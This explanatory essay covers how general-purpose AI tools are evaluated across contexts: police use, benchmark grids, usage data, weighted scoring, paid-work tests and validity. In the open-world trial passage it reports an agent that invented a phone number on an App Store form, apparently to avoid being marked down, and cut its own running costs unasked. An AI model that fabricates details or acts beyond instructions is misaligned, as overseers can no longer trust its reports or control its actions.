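# Evaluating general-purpose AI tools across many contexts and disclosing their capabilities and limits

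## What makes a general-purpose tool hard to evaluate

A general-purpose AI tool is a product, such as a chatbot, that people can use for many different jobs by typing an instruction. One person drafts a letter with it, another looks for a bug in a program, and a third asks about a rash. The maker does not know in advance which job a given customer will want done. Evaluating such a tool means gathering evidence about how well it does these jobs, for whom and under what conditions. Engineers have an established way to evaluate older kinds of AI that perform a single job, but it requires specifying the job beforehand, which nobody can do for a chatbot as a whole.

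### Models, tools and the supply chain

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers that a developer has fitted to text, images or other data. It can perform many distinct tasks and go into many products. The tool is what a person uses, which includes the model, its interface, its standing instructions and any added software. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the product around it, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Two tools that share a model can behave quite differently, so testing the model alone shows little about how either tool will behave. A task-specific system is an AI system that its makers build and test for one defined task, such as matching two photographs of a face.

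Several parties are involved in training a model and putting it to use. The model developer trains it. A downstream provider builds a product on another firm's model, such as the customer-service chatbot that Bengio and colleagues mention. A deploying organisation, such as a hospital or police force, puts the product into use, and a user types the request. One company may fill more than one of these roles, as OpenAI does with GPT-5 and ChatGPT.

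Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the developer of a task-specific system often works alongside the customer, and both know what the system is for. But a firm can fine-tune a general-purpose model (train it further on its own examples) without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer need not know the firm's purpose. The knowledge an evaluator would want is therefore split among several parties: the developer knows the training, the downstream provider knows the standing instructions, the deploying organisation knows the work, and often only the user knows what was asked.

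A context here is a combination of task, user, language and setting. Summarising a lease in English for a solicitor is one context, and summarising it in Amharic for a tenant is another. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. A capability claim is a statement, express or implied, about what a system can do beyond the items it was tested on. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models scored over 90% on a benchmark of undergraduate-level examination questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Those scores measure performance only on the benchmark's questions. Saying that a model knows law to undergraduate standard is a capability claim, and saying that it can help with a tenancy dispute is a much larger one.

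### Testing a system that has one task

The standard way to test a task-specific system is to run it on examples held back from training. Its developers collect inputs paired with known correct answers, train the system on most of them, then run it on the rest and count its mistakes. If it gets 30 of 1,000 wrong, its error rate is 3%. Because the system wasn't trained on those examples, the error rate is a fair estimate of how it will do on new cases of the same sort.

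Wang and colleagues attribute three properties to tests of task-specific systems. The tests have a clear target, because they measure the same objective that guided the training. Their scope is bounded, so evaluators can describe the inputs the system will receive and check that the test covers them. They are also reproducible, because a second evaluator can verify the result using the same inputs and metrics. These properties are expectations, and Wang and colleagues concede that evaluations of task-specific systems have technical and institutional problems of their own. But the expectations are reasonable, and regulators have based audit requirements on them.

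It is hard to decide what to measure when evaluating a general-purpose model. Developers first train a language model to predict missing or upcoming words in a text, but no customer wants that service for its own sake. Evaluators instead try to measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, or properties such as bias, with purpose-made questions, typically multiple-choice or yes/no. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between these capabilities and performance on a specific real task "often quite tenuous", because benchmark questions seldom resemble what people do with the models.

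The scope of a general-purpose tool is hard to define because new uses are so easy to create. In their preprint *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) of the University of Leeds observe that building a narrow system takes labelled data, specialist engineers and a good deal of money. That expense kept the number of systems low enough for auditors and regulators to keep up. With a general-purpose model, someone can create a new application just by writing a prompt. Evaluators have no list of uses from which to draw a representative sample, and any list would be out of date by the time testing finished.

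Reproducibility suffers because users adapt the same model in different ways, through prompts, fine-tuning and other changes. Wang and colleagues note that a model can behave in markedly different ways on what seems to be the same task. Bengio and colleagues add that outputs can differ even when the input is identical, and that irrelevant information in a mathematics problem can lower accuracy significantly. Two careful evaluators may thus report different scores for one model without either having made a mistake. Of the three properties, reproducibility is probably the easiest to recover. An evaluator can record the exact prompt, settings and version and repeat each run several times, so that somebody else can check the result. But the result then applies only to that configuration, and most readers take a model's score to mean much more than that.

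Wang and colleagues see a further difficulty in any evaluation of a model by itself, which they call the "framing trap": it leaves out the people, habits and institutions around the system, and for a general-purpose model these change with every use. (They go on to argue that law should mostly regulate uses and consequences instead of models.)

### A face match and a witness statement

British police forces use both single-purpose and general-purpose AI. Relins and Birks contrast facial recognition systems, which decide whether two images match, with general-purpose models that an officer can prompt to summarise a witness statement.

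When police have a photograph of an unknown person, from a doorbell camera for instance, they can search it against images of people taken in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the volume at around 25,000 searches a month, over some 19 million images. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software then in use, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The test used photographs of 401 people, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, whose identities were known. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had another picture in a reference database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 searches for people who had none. Two rates follow:

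- The true positive identification rate is the number of searches that return the right person, divided by the number of searches in which that person is in the database.
- The false positive identification rate is the number of searches that return somebody above the match threshold, divided by the number in which the person is absent.

The threshold is the similarity score at which the software counts two faces as a match. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.9, the true positive rate was 91.9% and there were no false positives; at 0.8 the true and false positive rates were 99.0% and 2.7%, and at 0.7 they were 99.8% and 32.6%. A police force can use these figures to choose a threshold. The laboratory could also compare results by group, and it found large disparities. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects,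 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects, and it reached 9.9% for black women. The Home Office responded by buying a different algorithm, which independent testers had found usable at settings with no significant demographic variation.

Most of the test photographs were of good quality, and the live database holds roughly a hundred times as many images as the test database, so the rates will not carry over exactly to a blurred still from a car park. But nobody disputes what counts as a mistake, because the software either returned the right person or did not.

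Suppose an officer pastes a witness statement into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The witness says she saw a man in a dark coat run out of a shop, thought she had seen him once before, and was not wearing her glasses. The summary leaves out the glasses. That may be acceptable to a sergeant allocating the case, but it is a serious error for a prosecutor weighing the identification. Relins and Birks point out that people can express one fact in many valid ways, that faulty reasoning can contain correct facts, and that a summary can omit relevant evidence or mislead without containing a false statement. Whether a summary is fit for use depends on its soundness, completeness, framing and relevance to the decision, and how much each of these matters varies with the task and the reader.

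So evaluators have to make several decisions before they can measure an error rate for summaries. They must decide what the summary is for, which facts from each statement it has to contain, whether to count errors per fact or per summary, and whether an invented detail is worse than a missing one. They need markers, a rule for when the markers disagree, and a sample that includes statements from children, people speaking through interpreters and witnesses who ramble. They must also fix the prompt, the model version and the number of runs. A result such as "4% of summaries contained a serious error" would then be meaningful for that purpose and that kind of statement.

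Even then, the purpose may change. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that is first produced for administrative convenience but later used by a supervisor to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. They also doubt that human review can make up for the missing error rate, since a reviewer can verify an analysis only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to save. This argument holds for omissions but is less convincing for invented details, which a reader can often catch by searching the statement for them.

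Users also give a tool different tasks from the ones it was tested on. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an appeal against sentence, *R v Jerome Gibson*, in which a police officer had uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. The officer asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", written to reach the higher harm category for sentencing. A test of how faithfully Copilot summarises interviews would have used the same kind of document but missed this use. An exaggerated statement might even have counted as a success if judged by the officer's instruction.

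### Pausing deployment or testing one use at a time

Relins and Birks conclude that police should pause operational deployment of general-purpose models until policing-specific evaluation methods and findings are sufficient to show how the models behave where officers would use them. A face match is also uncertain, they say, but it comes with an error rate and a record of known failures. They also argue that the evidence has to come first because a tool becomes very hard to withdraw once staff depend on it and ministers have promised savings from it. Such promises are already being made. In June 2026 the UK announced a national hub for police AI that could, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026), free up 3,000 officers.

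Police have paused only some uses of AI. In June, IBTimes UK reported in *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) that forces in England and Wales had stopped using AI in court statements over worries about accuracy. In October, Thorne described in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) an instruction to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements.

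There is a decent case for stopping short of a general pause, because a bounded use of a general tool is itself a task. If a force fixes the prompt, the type of document and the permitted answers, an evaluator again has a defined target and scope, whatever else the model might do. Relins and Birks disagree, though some of the better evidence against their view comes from their own work. They argue that a system built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose, however narrow its intended use, because it inherits the model's weaknesses.

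In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), Relins and Birks used a small language model, a version of Llama 3 they had fine-tuned, to grade the evidence for mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in each of 2,977 incident logs from one UK police force. They ran the model five times on every passage for each indicator because single runs often disagreed. They started with four grades of evidence but reduced these to three because the model could not consistently distinguish "weak" from "moderate" across runs. One reviewer then checked 250 passages by hand.

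The model's "no evidence" labels were right more than 96% of the time for every indicator. Its "strong evidence" labels were right in all 57 cases of mental ill health but only 16 of 34 cases of substance misuse. The substance misuse errors included treating a single instance of drug use as long-term abuse and confusing alcohol with illegal drugs. Correcting for such errors cut the estimated share of incidents with any sign of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0%. Relins and Birks consider the corrected totals defensible but the individual labels too unreliable for deciding which cases deserve attention.

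These error rates for a bounded use of a general-purpose model clearly support using it to estimate demand across a force, but not to triage individual people. They are in tension with the pair's broader claim that no established methodology exists for building evidence before deployment, but they don't refute the pair's argument. The output was a label from a short list, which is far easier to mark than a page of prose. The researchers who tested the model tuned the prompts to that model and one set of logs, and they warn other researchers to expect to repeat that work. A police force that wanted the same assurance about summaries would first have to decide what the summaries were for, what they should contain and how to mark them, and a change of model could undo the result. But the pair's condition for ending the pause is evidence about specific uses, so forces could reasonably lift it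 one use at a time.

That route suits an organisation with a handful of uses in mind. A chatbot has more possible uses than its maker could ever test. The maker has to decide which tasks, users and settings to test, what it can claim about the rest, and whom to inform, since the downstream provider, the deploying organisation and the person typing the request each have a different decision to make. A maker of face-matching software can largely treat these questions as settled.

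## Choosing which tasks, users and settings to test

Testing a chatbot across contexts takes five steps: list the contexts that matter, find or write test items for each, decide what to measure besides accuracy, run the tests, and report the results for each context before averaging them. The first step requires most of the judgement, because if evaluators leave out Amharic, for example, they won't learn from the results that the tool is poor at it.

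### A grid of scenarios and measures

The historical model for such a test is HELM, which Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They first classified everything they might want to test, then chose what to test, so that readers could see what was missing. In the resulting grid, each row is a scenario, meaning a combination of task, domain and language, such as answering questions about medicine in English. Each column is a type of measure. The 2022 version had 16 core scenarios and seven types of measure: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team filled 98 of the 112 cells.

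The extra columns matter because a model can be accurate and still be a bad choice. Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Robustness measures how well the score holds up when testers make changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding typing errors. Harmful output needs its own count because a model with a high accuracy score can still occasionally produce abuse or dangerous advice. Cost determines whether a buyer can afford the best model. Measuring only accuracy can also push developers in the wrong direction. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always guesses. Guessing raises its score on multiple-choice medical questions but does harm when a clinician relies on the answer.

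The easiest test items to obtain are ones that other researchers have already published. HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM with ten scenarios, takes its medical questions from MedQA and its legal ones from LegalBench. Anyone can repeat such a test, but developers can also train on the items, deliberately or by accident. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment with "cheating" models trained on the test sets of all ten HELM Lite scenarios. Writing new items and keeping them private avoids this problem but makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

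*VHELM* (2024) extends the grid to models that take images as well as text, and treats the way the tester prompts the model as a separate component of every run. No single grid seems to have replaced HELM by 2026. Evaluators have instead added other kinds of test, which Kapoor and colleagues list in order of increasing complexity: single questions, open-ended chat, tests of agents (models that carry out a series of actions using software), and long tasks in the real world.

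### Finding out what people use chatbots for

Evaluators can list tasks using existing classifications of work. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations into work activities. In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers matched chatbot conversations to these activities and separated what the user wants to do from what the AI does. Someone who asks how to print a document wants to operate office equipment, but the chatbot is teaching, so a test here should check how well it explains.

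Job descriptions are an incomplete guide, though. OpenAI compared the work messages of people in eight occupation groups, including law, sales and engineering, with the activities that O*NET lists for their jobs. It concluded that AI may be changing the boundaries of people's roles. An evaluator who tests only legal tasks for lawyers could therefore miss much of what lawyers ask for. O*NET also leaves out what people do outside paid work.

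Records of real use fill part of this gap. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks on its chatbot site, Claude.ai, with the ten most common making up 24% of sampled conversations. By February that share had fallen to 19%, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so a test of the ten most common tasks would have left out about four-fifths of use. The February data came from a sample of one million conversations on Claude.ai and Anthropic's programming interface. In the same data, Anthropic found that experienced users were more likely to get successful responses, so results from a panel of experts will probably overstate the tool's performance. In June, Anthropic began labelling what each conversation produces, which should make it easier to write realistic test items.

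OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes only accounts that individuals manage, and leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to OpenAI's notes on the first release of these data, it samples 100,000 messages a month from adults. Language models sort the messages by topic, by whether they relate to work, and by whether the user is asking something, requesting a task or expressing a feeling or view, and no researcher reads them. OpenAI then adds random noise to the counts to make it hard to infer anything about a particular message from the published figures.

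These precautions protect users but make rare contexts hard to find. The noise distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones, and OpenAI groups uncommon work activities as "Other". Its broad topics also hide some common contexts, since health questions fall under "practical guidance" and translation under "writing".

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used the crowd-work site Clickworker to pay 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. They sorted the conversations once by OpenAI's 24 detailed topics and again with a clustering method, which groups similar conversations without preset categories. The clusters were more informative than the topics. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, with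 7.2% of conversations. Health was the largest in India and Brazil, current affairs came second in Nigeria, and earning money online was among the top five in India and Pakistan. Personal use made up more than half of conversations in every country.

The conversations were also less tidy than most test questions. One of the pair read 400 that a classifier had labelled as expressive, and nearly all also contained a request. A Nigerian user, for example, had paid a large sum to an online seller who then went silent, and wanted to know what to do. In India, 69% of expressive conversations were in English, compared with 89% of those in which the user wanted a task done. An evaluator who writes short, impersonal questions in English will miss much of this.

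Some contexts need to be broken down further. A grid with a single row for "health", for example, would miss important differences among health conversations. Richardson, Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) sorted over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot from January 2026 into 12 main types of request, and checked their automatic labels against those of human experts. They also recorded whom each question was about, and how use varied with the device and time of day.

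All these samples leave some people out. Two-thirds of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants were men, all were comfortable with online work, and anyone with a very private history could decline to share it. A more serious problem for choosing contexts is that the samples miss people who tried a chatbot, found it bad at their language and gave up. When a tool works badly in a context, people use it less there, and the low recorded use then looks like a reason not to test that context. Evaluators therefore have to add some contexts by hand, because mistakes there would be serious or because the tool may be serving a small group badly. They will also need to revise the list as developers monitor use after release.

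### Weighting the results by use

Usage shares are also useful for combining the scores. If w is a context's share of use and s is the success rate in that context, expected performance over n contexts is

E = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where the shares add up to 1. Each request has to belong to exactly one context, so a health question in a less common language must go under one heading or get a heading of its own.

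Suppose a software company and a community health service are each choosing between two models, and an evaluator has tested both in four contexts. The figures are invented.

| Context | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate | Share of use, software company | Share of use, health service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Summarising | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
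| Health questions | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| A less common language | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

For the software company, model A's expected performance is (0.60 × 0.95) + (0.30 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.60) + (0.05 × 0.40) = 0.89, and model B's is 0.80. For the health service, B leads by 0.78 to 0.64. The models are the same in both cases, so no single ranking would suit both buyers. A plain average doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to giving each context a share of 0.25. (Here it would put B ahead, by 0.78 to 0.71.)

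Buyers seldom know exactly how their use is divided among contexts, but they can work out how large an error would change which tool has the higher average. If coding stays twice as common as summarising, and the other two contexts stay equal, A leads until those two together reach about a third of all use. They make up a tenth at the software company, so it can be fairly confident that A has the higher average.

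The evaluator should also report the worst context. At the software company, model A fails 60% of requests in the less common language. These are one request in twenty, so the failures lower the average by only three percentage points. But the employees who make these requests may work mostly in that language, in which case their success rate is close to 0.40. With both figures, the company can see that A has an average of 0.89 and a worst context of 0.40, while B has an average of 0.80 and a worst context of 0.75. It might still choose A and give those employees a different tool.

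The lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. With 100 test items, a model whose true success rate is 0.75 could easily score anywhere between 0.67 and 0.83, so a context that scores badly is worth retesting with fresh items before drawing conclusions from it. Success rates also count a wrong dose and a clumsy summary as one failure each, so a buyer may want to set a minimum score for health questions regardless of how often people ask them.

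### Which results developers publish

Developers' launch announcements seldom give a buyer enough information to fill in such a table. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and recorded every benchmark in each release's main announcement. It found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in a single release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements it analysed.

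The popular benchmarks are also a poor match for what people do with chatbots. By Baack and colleagues' classification, ten of the top 15 test mathematics at least in part, and only one tests performance across languages. Developers don't agree on what to call the benchmarks, either. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one; others filed it under headings such as "Reasoning". (Whether a score measures what its name suggests is a further question, about validity.)

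None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias, harmful output or resistance to attack. Developers usually put such results in model cards, the documents that describe a model, its tests and its limits. Baack and colleagues deliberately excluded model cards, so their finding covers only what developers advertise, and developers may still have run the tests. They conclude that developers use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. That is hard to dispute, since developers helped make 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own results. But some of the fragmentation arises simply because new abilities need new tests. All 12 of the strategic planning benchmarks, for example, date from 2025. A buyer who wants to compare two models will usually need somebody to test both in the same contexts.

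### Testing on paid work

Most popular benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. Evaluators can get closer to real work by using jobs that somebody has already been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

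In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the latest scores, from November 2026, as 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise probably comes from better elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. For the mid-2026 results, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

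This realism takes a lot of money and time. Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 work samples at an average of $41 each, or about $22,500, and rejected many of them. An evaluator takes 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, so three votes on each project take more than 130 hours per agent. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, or up to $36,000 for the full set.

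The Center built an AI judge to save labour. It ranked the models well but scored them far too high, giving GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. AI judges still struggle to operate the software needed to check some submissions. One brief, for example, asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and supplied a crude model that didn't match it, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

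Like any other test, the index covers only some contexts. It includes 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and leaves out jobs that involve dealing with a client, working in a team or waiting to see results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The headline rate averages very different kinds of work, and with only about ten projects per category, an architect can learn little from the index about architecture.

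### Following a few long tasks closely

Kapoor and colleagues recommend going further in the same direction with "open-world evaluations". The evaluator gives an agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a live setting with real users or services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human. The evaluator then reads the agent's logs instead of relying on a single score.

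In a first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The trial was meant to test how the agent handled the forms, certificates and policies involved in publication, more than its programming. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of where its login details were.

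Apple's approval alone would have made this look like a complete success. The logs showed that the agent had made up a phone number when filling in a form. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. The logs also showed that the agent had cut its own running costs from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, which Apple's reviewers either missed or accepted.

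The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Setting up the trial took another $50 and eight hours of staff time. Other open-world evaluations have cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars. Someone with the right expertise also has to judge the result, and the logs can be too long to read in full.

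Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. A single success shows that a task is possible but gives little evidence of how often the agent would manage it, so evaluators can't use it to estimate the success rate in the formula above. It can still help them decide what to include in the grid. After the iPhone trial, a sensible evaluator would add a test of what an agent does when a form requires information the agent doesn't have.

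## What a test result can and cannot establish

A claim about a model's capabilities, such as that it can reason or that a law firm could use it, is an inference from test results. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports that inference, so it depends on the conclusion as well as the test. For example, an exam score can be strong evidence that a model can answer similar questions but weak evidence that a law firm could use it.

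### From a score to a claim

Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 multiple-choice law questions correctly. People might draw any of these conclusions from its score of 90%, but each needs evidence beyond the score.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model scored 90% on these questions | A correct answer key, and a record of the prompt, settings and model version |
| It would score about 90% on other questions like these | A fair sample from a larger pool, no overlap with the training data, and a margin of error |
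| It can answer legal questions | Similar results in other areas of law, with other wordings and without answer options |
| It can reason | A definition of reasoning, agreement with other tests of it, and a way to rule out memory |
| It is fit for a particular kind of legal work | Results on that work, under the conditions in which lawyers will use it, and a decision about which errors they can tolerate |

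Even generalizing from these questions to similar ones takes some care. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because a different draw of questions would have produced a different score. For the law exam, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points either way. Two models' scores can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without showing which model would do better on new questions.

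Fitness for legal work doesn't depend on whether the model can reason. If exam scores reliably predicted how well models review leases, a firm could use the scores without knowing what ability produced them. A model that reasons well may still be unfit because it invents precedents or can't open the client's files.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested and whether the two match. The last question is the hard one, and answering it requires a more detailed account of validity.

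### Five kinds of validity applied to one exam

The guide summarises a longer paper, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which uses five kinds of validity from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. The paper first distinguishes claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which is abstract. For example, accuracy on textbook algebra questions is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim about a criterion that the test measures directly depends mostly on content and external validity, while a claim about a construct needs all five kinds.

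Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be hard for non-experts to answer, even with Google. Developers have presented GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". The researchers consider an even broader claim, that a high score shows general reasoning ability, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced the test.

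A test has content validity for a claim if it covers everything the claim is about. GPQA covers a good deal of graduate science, though it may miss some topics. It has no questions about weighing conflicting testimony or planning a house move, which general reasoning presumably includes.

Criterion validity is the extent to which test scores agree with an accepted outcome or standard. It can be concurrent, when the scores agree with another established measure taken under the same conditions, or predictive, when they forecast later results. Human experts' scores on GPQA provide some evidence of its concurrent validity, but nobody had checked whether a model's GPQA score predicts its later performance on specialised scientific work.

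Construct validity concerns whether the test measures the intended ability and nothing else. Salaudeen and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- Structural validity requires the parts of the test to reflect the parts of the ability.
- Convergent validity requires scores to rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability.
- Discriminant validity requires scores not to track tests of different abilities.

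GPQA scores are the weakest part of the case for general reasoning, because a model could answer a question by working it out or by remembering something similar, and the score doesn't show which it did.

A test result has external validity if it also holds in other settings. GPQA resembles a university exam, so its results may carry over to similar exams. Finding out whether they carry over to questions without answer options requires a separate test.

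Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the interpretation of a test result. An employer who takes a GPQA score as proof of general reasoning might replace scientists with a tool that can't do their work. Consequential validity differs from the other kinds because the harm from believing a claim doesn't make the claim less true, but that harm does help determine how much evidence to demand. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend stricter conditions and independent replication for a claim about reasoning in medical triage, and less evidence for one about puzzle games.

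GPQA accuracy is decent evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, but poor evidence of general reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a test can fail to support a broad claim and still be useful for a narrow one. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

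### Comparing tests of reasoning with tests of knowledge

Much of the missing evidence on construct validity has since appeared, for benchmarks in general. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They dropped eight benchmarks because of ceiling effects or formatting problems. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities and the benchmarks measure them, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark.

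Tests with different labels often didn't measure different abilities. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with those on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as rankings within each group agreed with each other. A statistical model with one shared ability also predicted answers to individual questions about as well as one with two. The method can detect differences, since it clearly separated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests from tests of whether it refuses harmless ones.

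BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows how a test can measure something other than what its name suggests. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that merely reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more similarly to the reasoning benchmarks than to the other bias benchmarks. They also compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

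This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model. Larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes model rankings similar across benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove that general factor. It would also explain why models that score well on exams often perform well elsewhere. But a developer who reports a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark has given little reason to call the measured ability "reasoning" rather than "knowledge".

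### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark authors justify their tests. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers cut the list to 445. Each remaining paper introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

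Reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering four links in a chain: the phenomenon that the authors wanted to measure, the task they chose to represent it, the metric they used to score it, and the claims they made from the results. Their main findings were:

- 78.2% of papers defined the phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 61.2% treated the phenomenon as a combination of several abilities.
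- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones.
- 12.3% took all their items from data that happened to be readily available.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

The 16.0% figure is the most troubling for people who read leaderboards, because without a margin of error they can't tell whether a model scored higher because it is better or by chance. The source of a benchmark's items also affects what a score can establish. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger ones.

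Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for models possibly training on the items, and compare models statistically. They should also analyse the models' errors and justify the claim that the test measures the phenomenon. Measuring only the phenomenon can be hard. For example, a reasoning test that requires answers in a strict format also tests formatting, so its designers might allow retries or test formatting separately.

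The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded only 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, which may be better or worse.

### Saying what "capable" means

Even after evaluators precisely define the phenomenon they are testing, they must still decide how to turn right and wrong answers into a measure of ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that anyone who reports a score has already assumed a way to do this, usually without stating it.

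Most benchmarks report an average, which fits classical test theory, a model of exam scores from the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

Classical test theory assumes that errors in test scores are random and unrelated to ability, so they cancel out over many tests. It counts every question equally. Item response theory instead estimates an ability that makes the pattern of answers likely, given how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Many modern school and university admissions tests use this method. Other theories describe capability as a set of skills and specify which skills each question requires.

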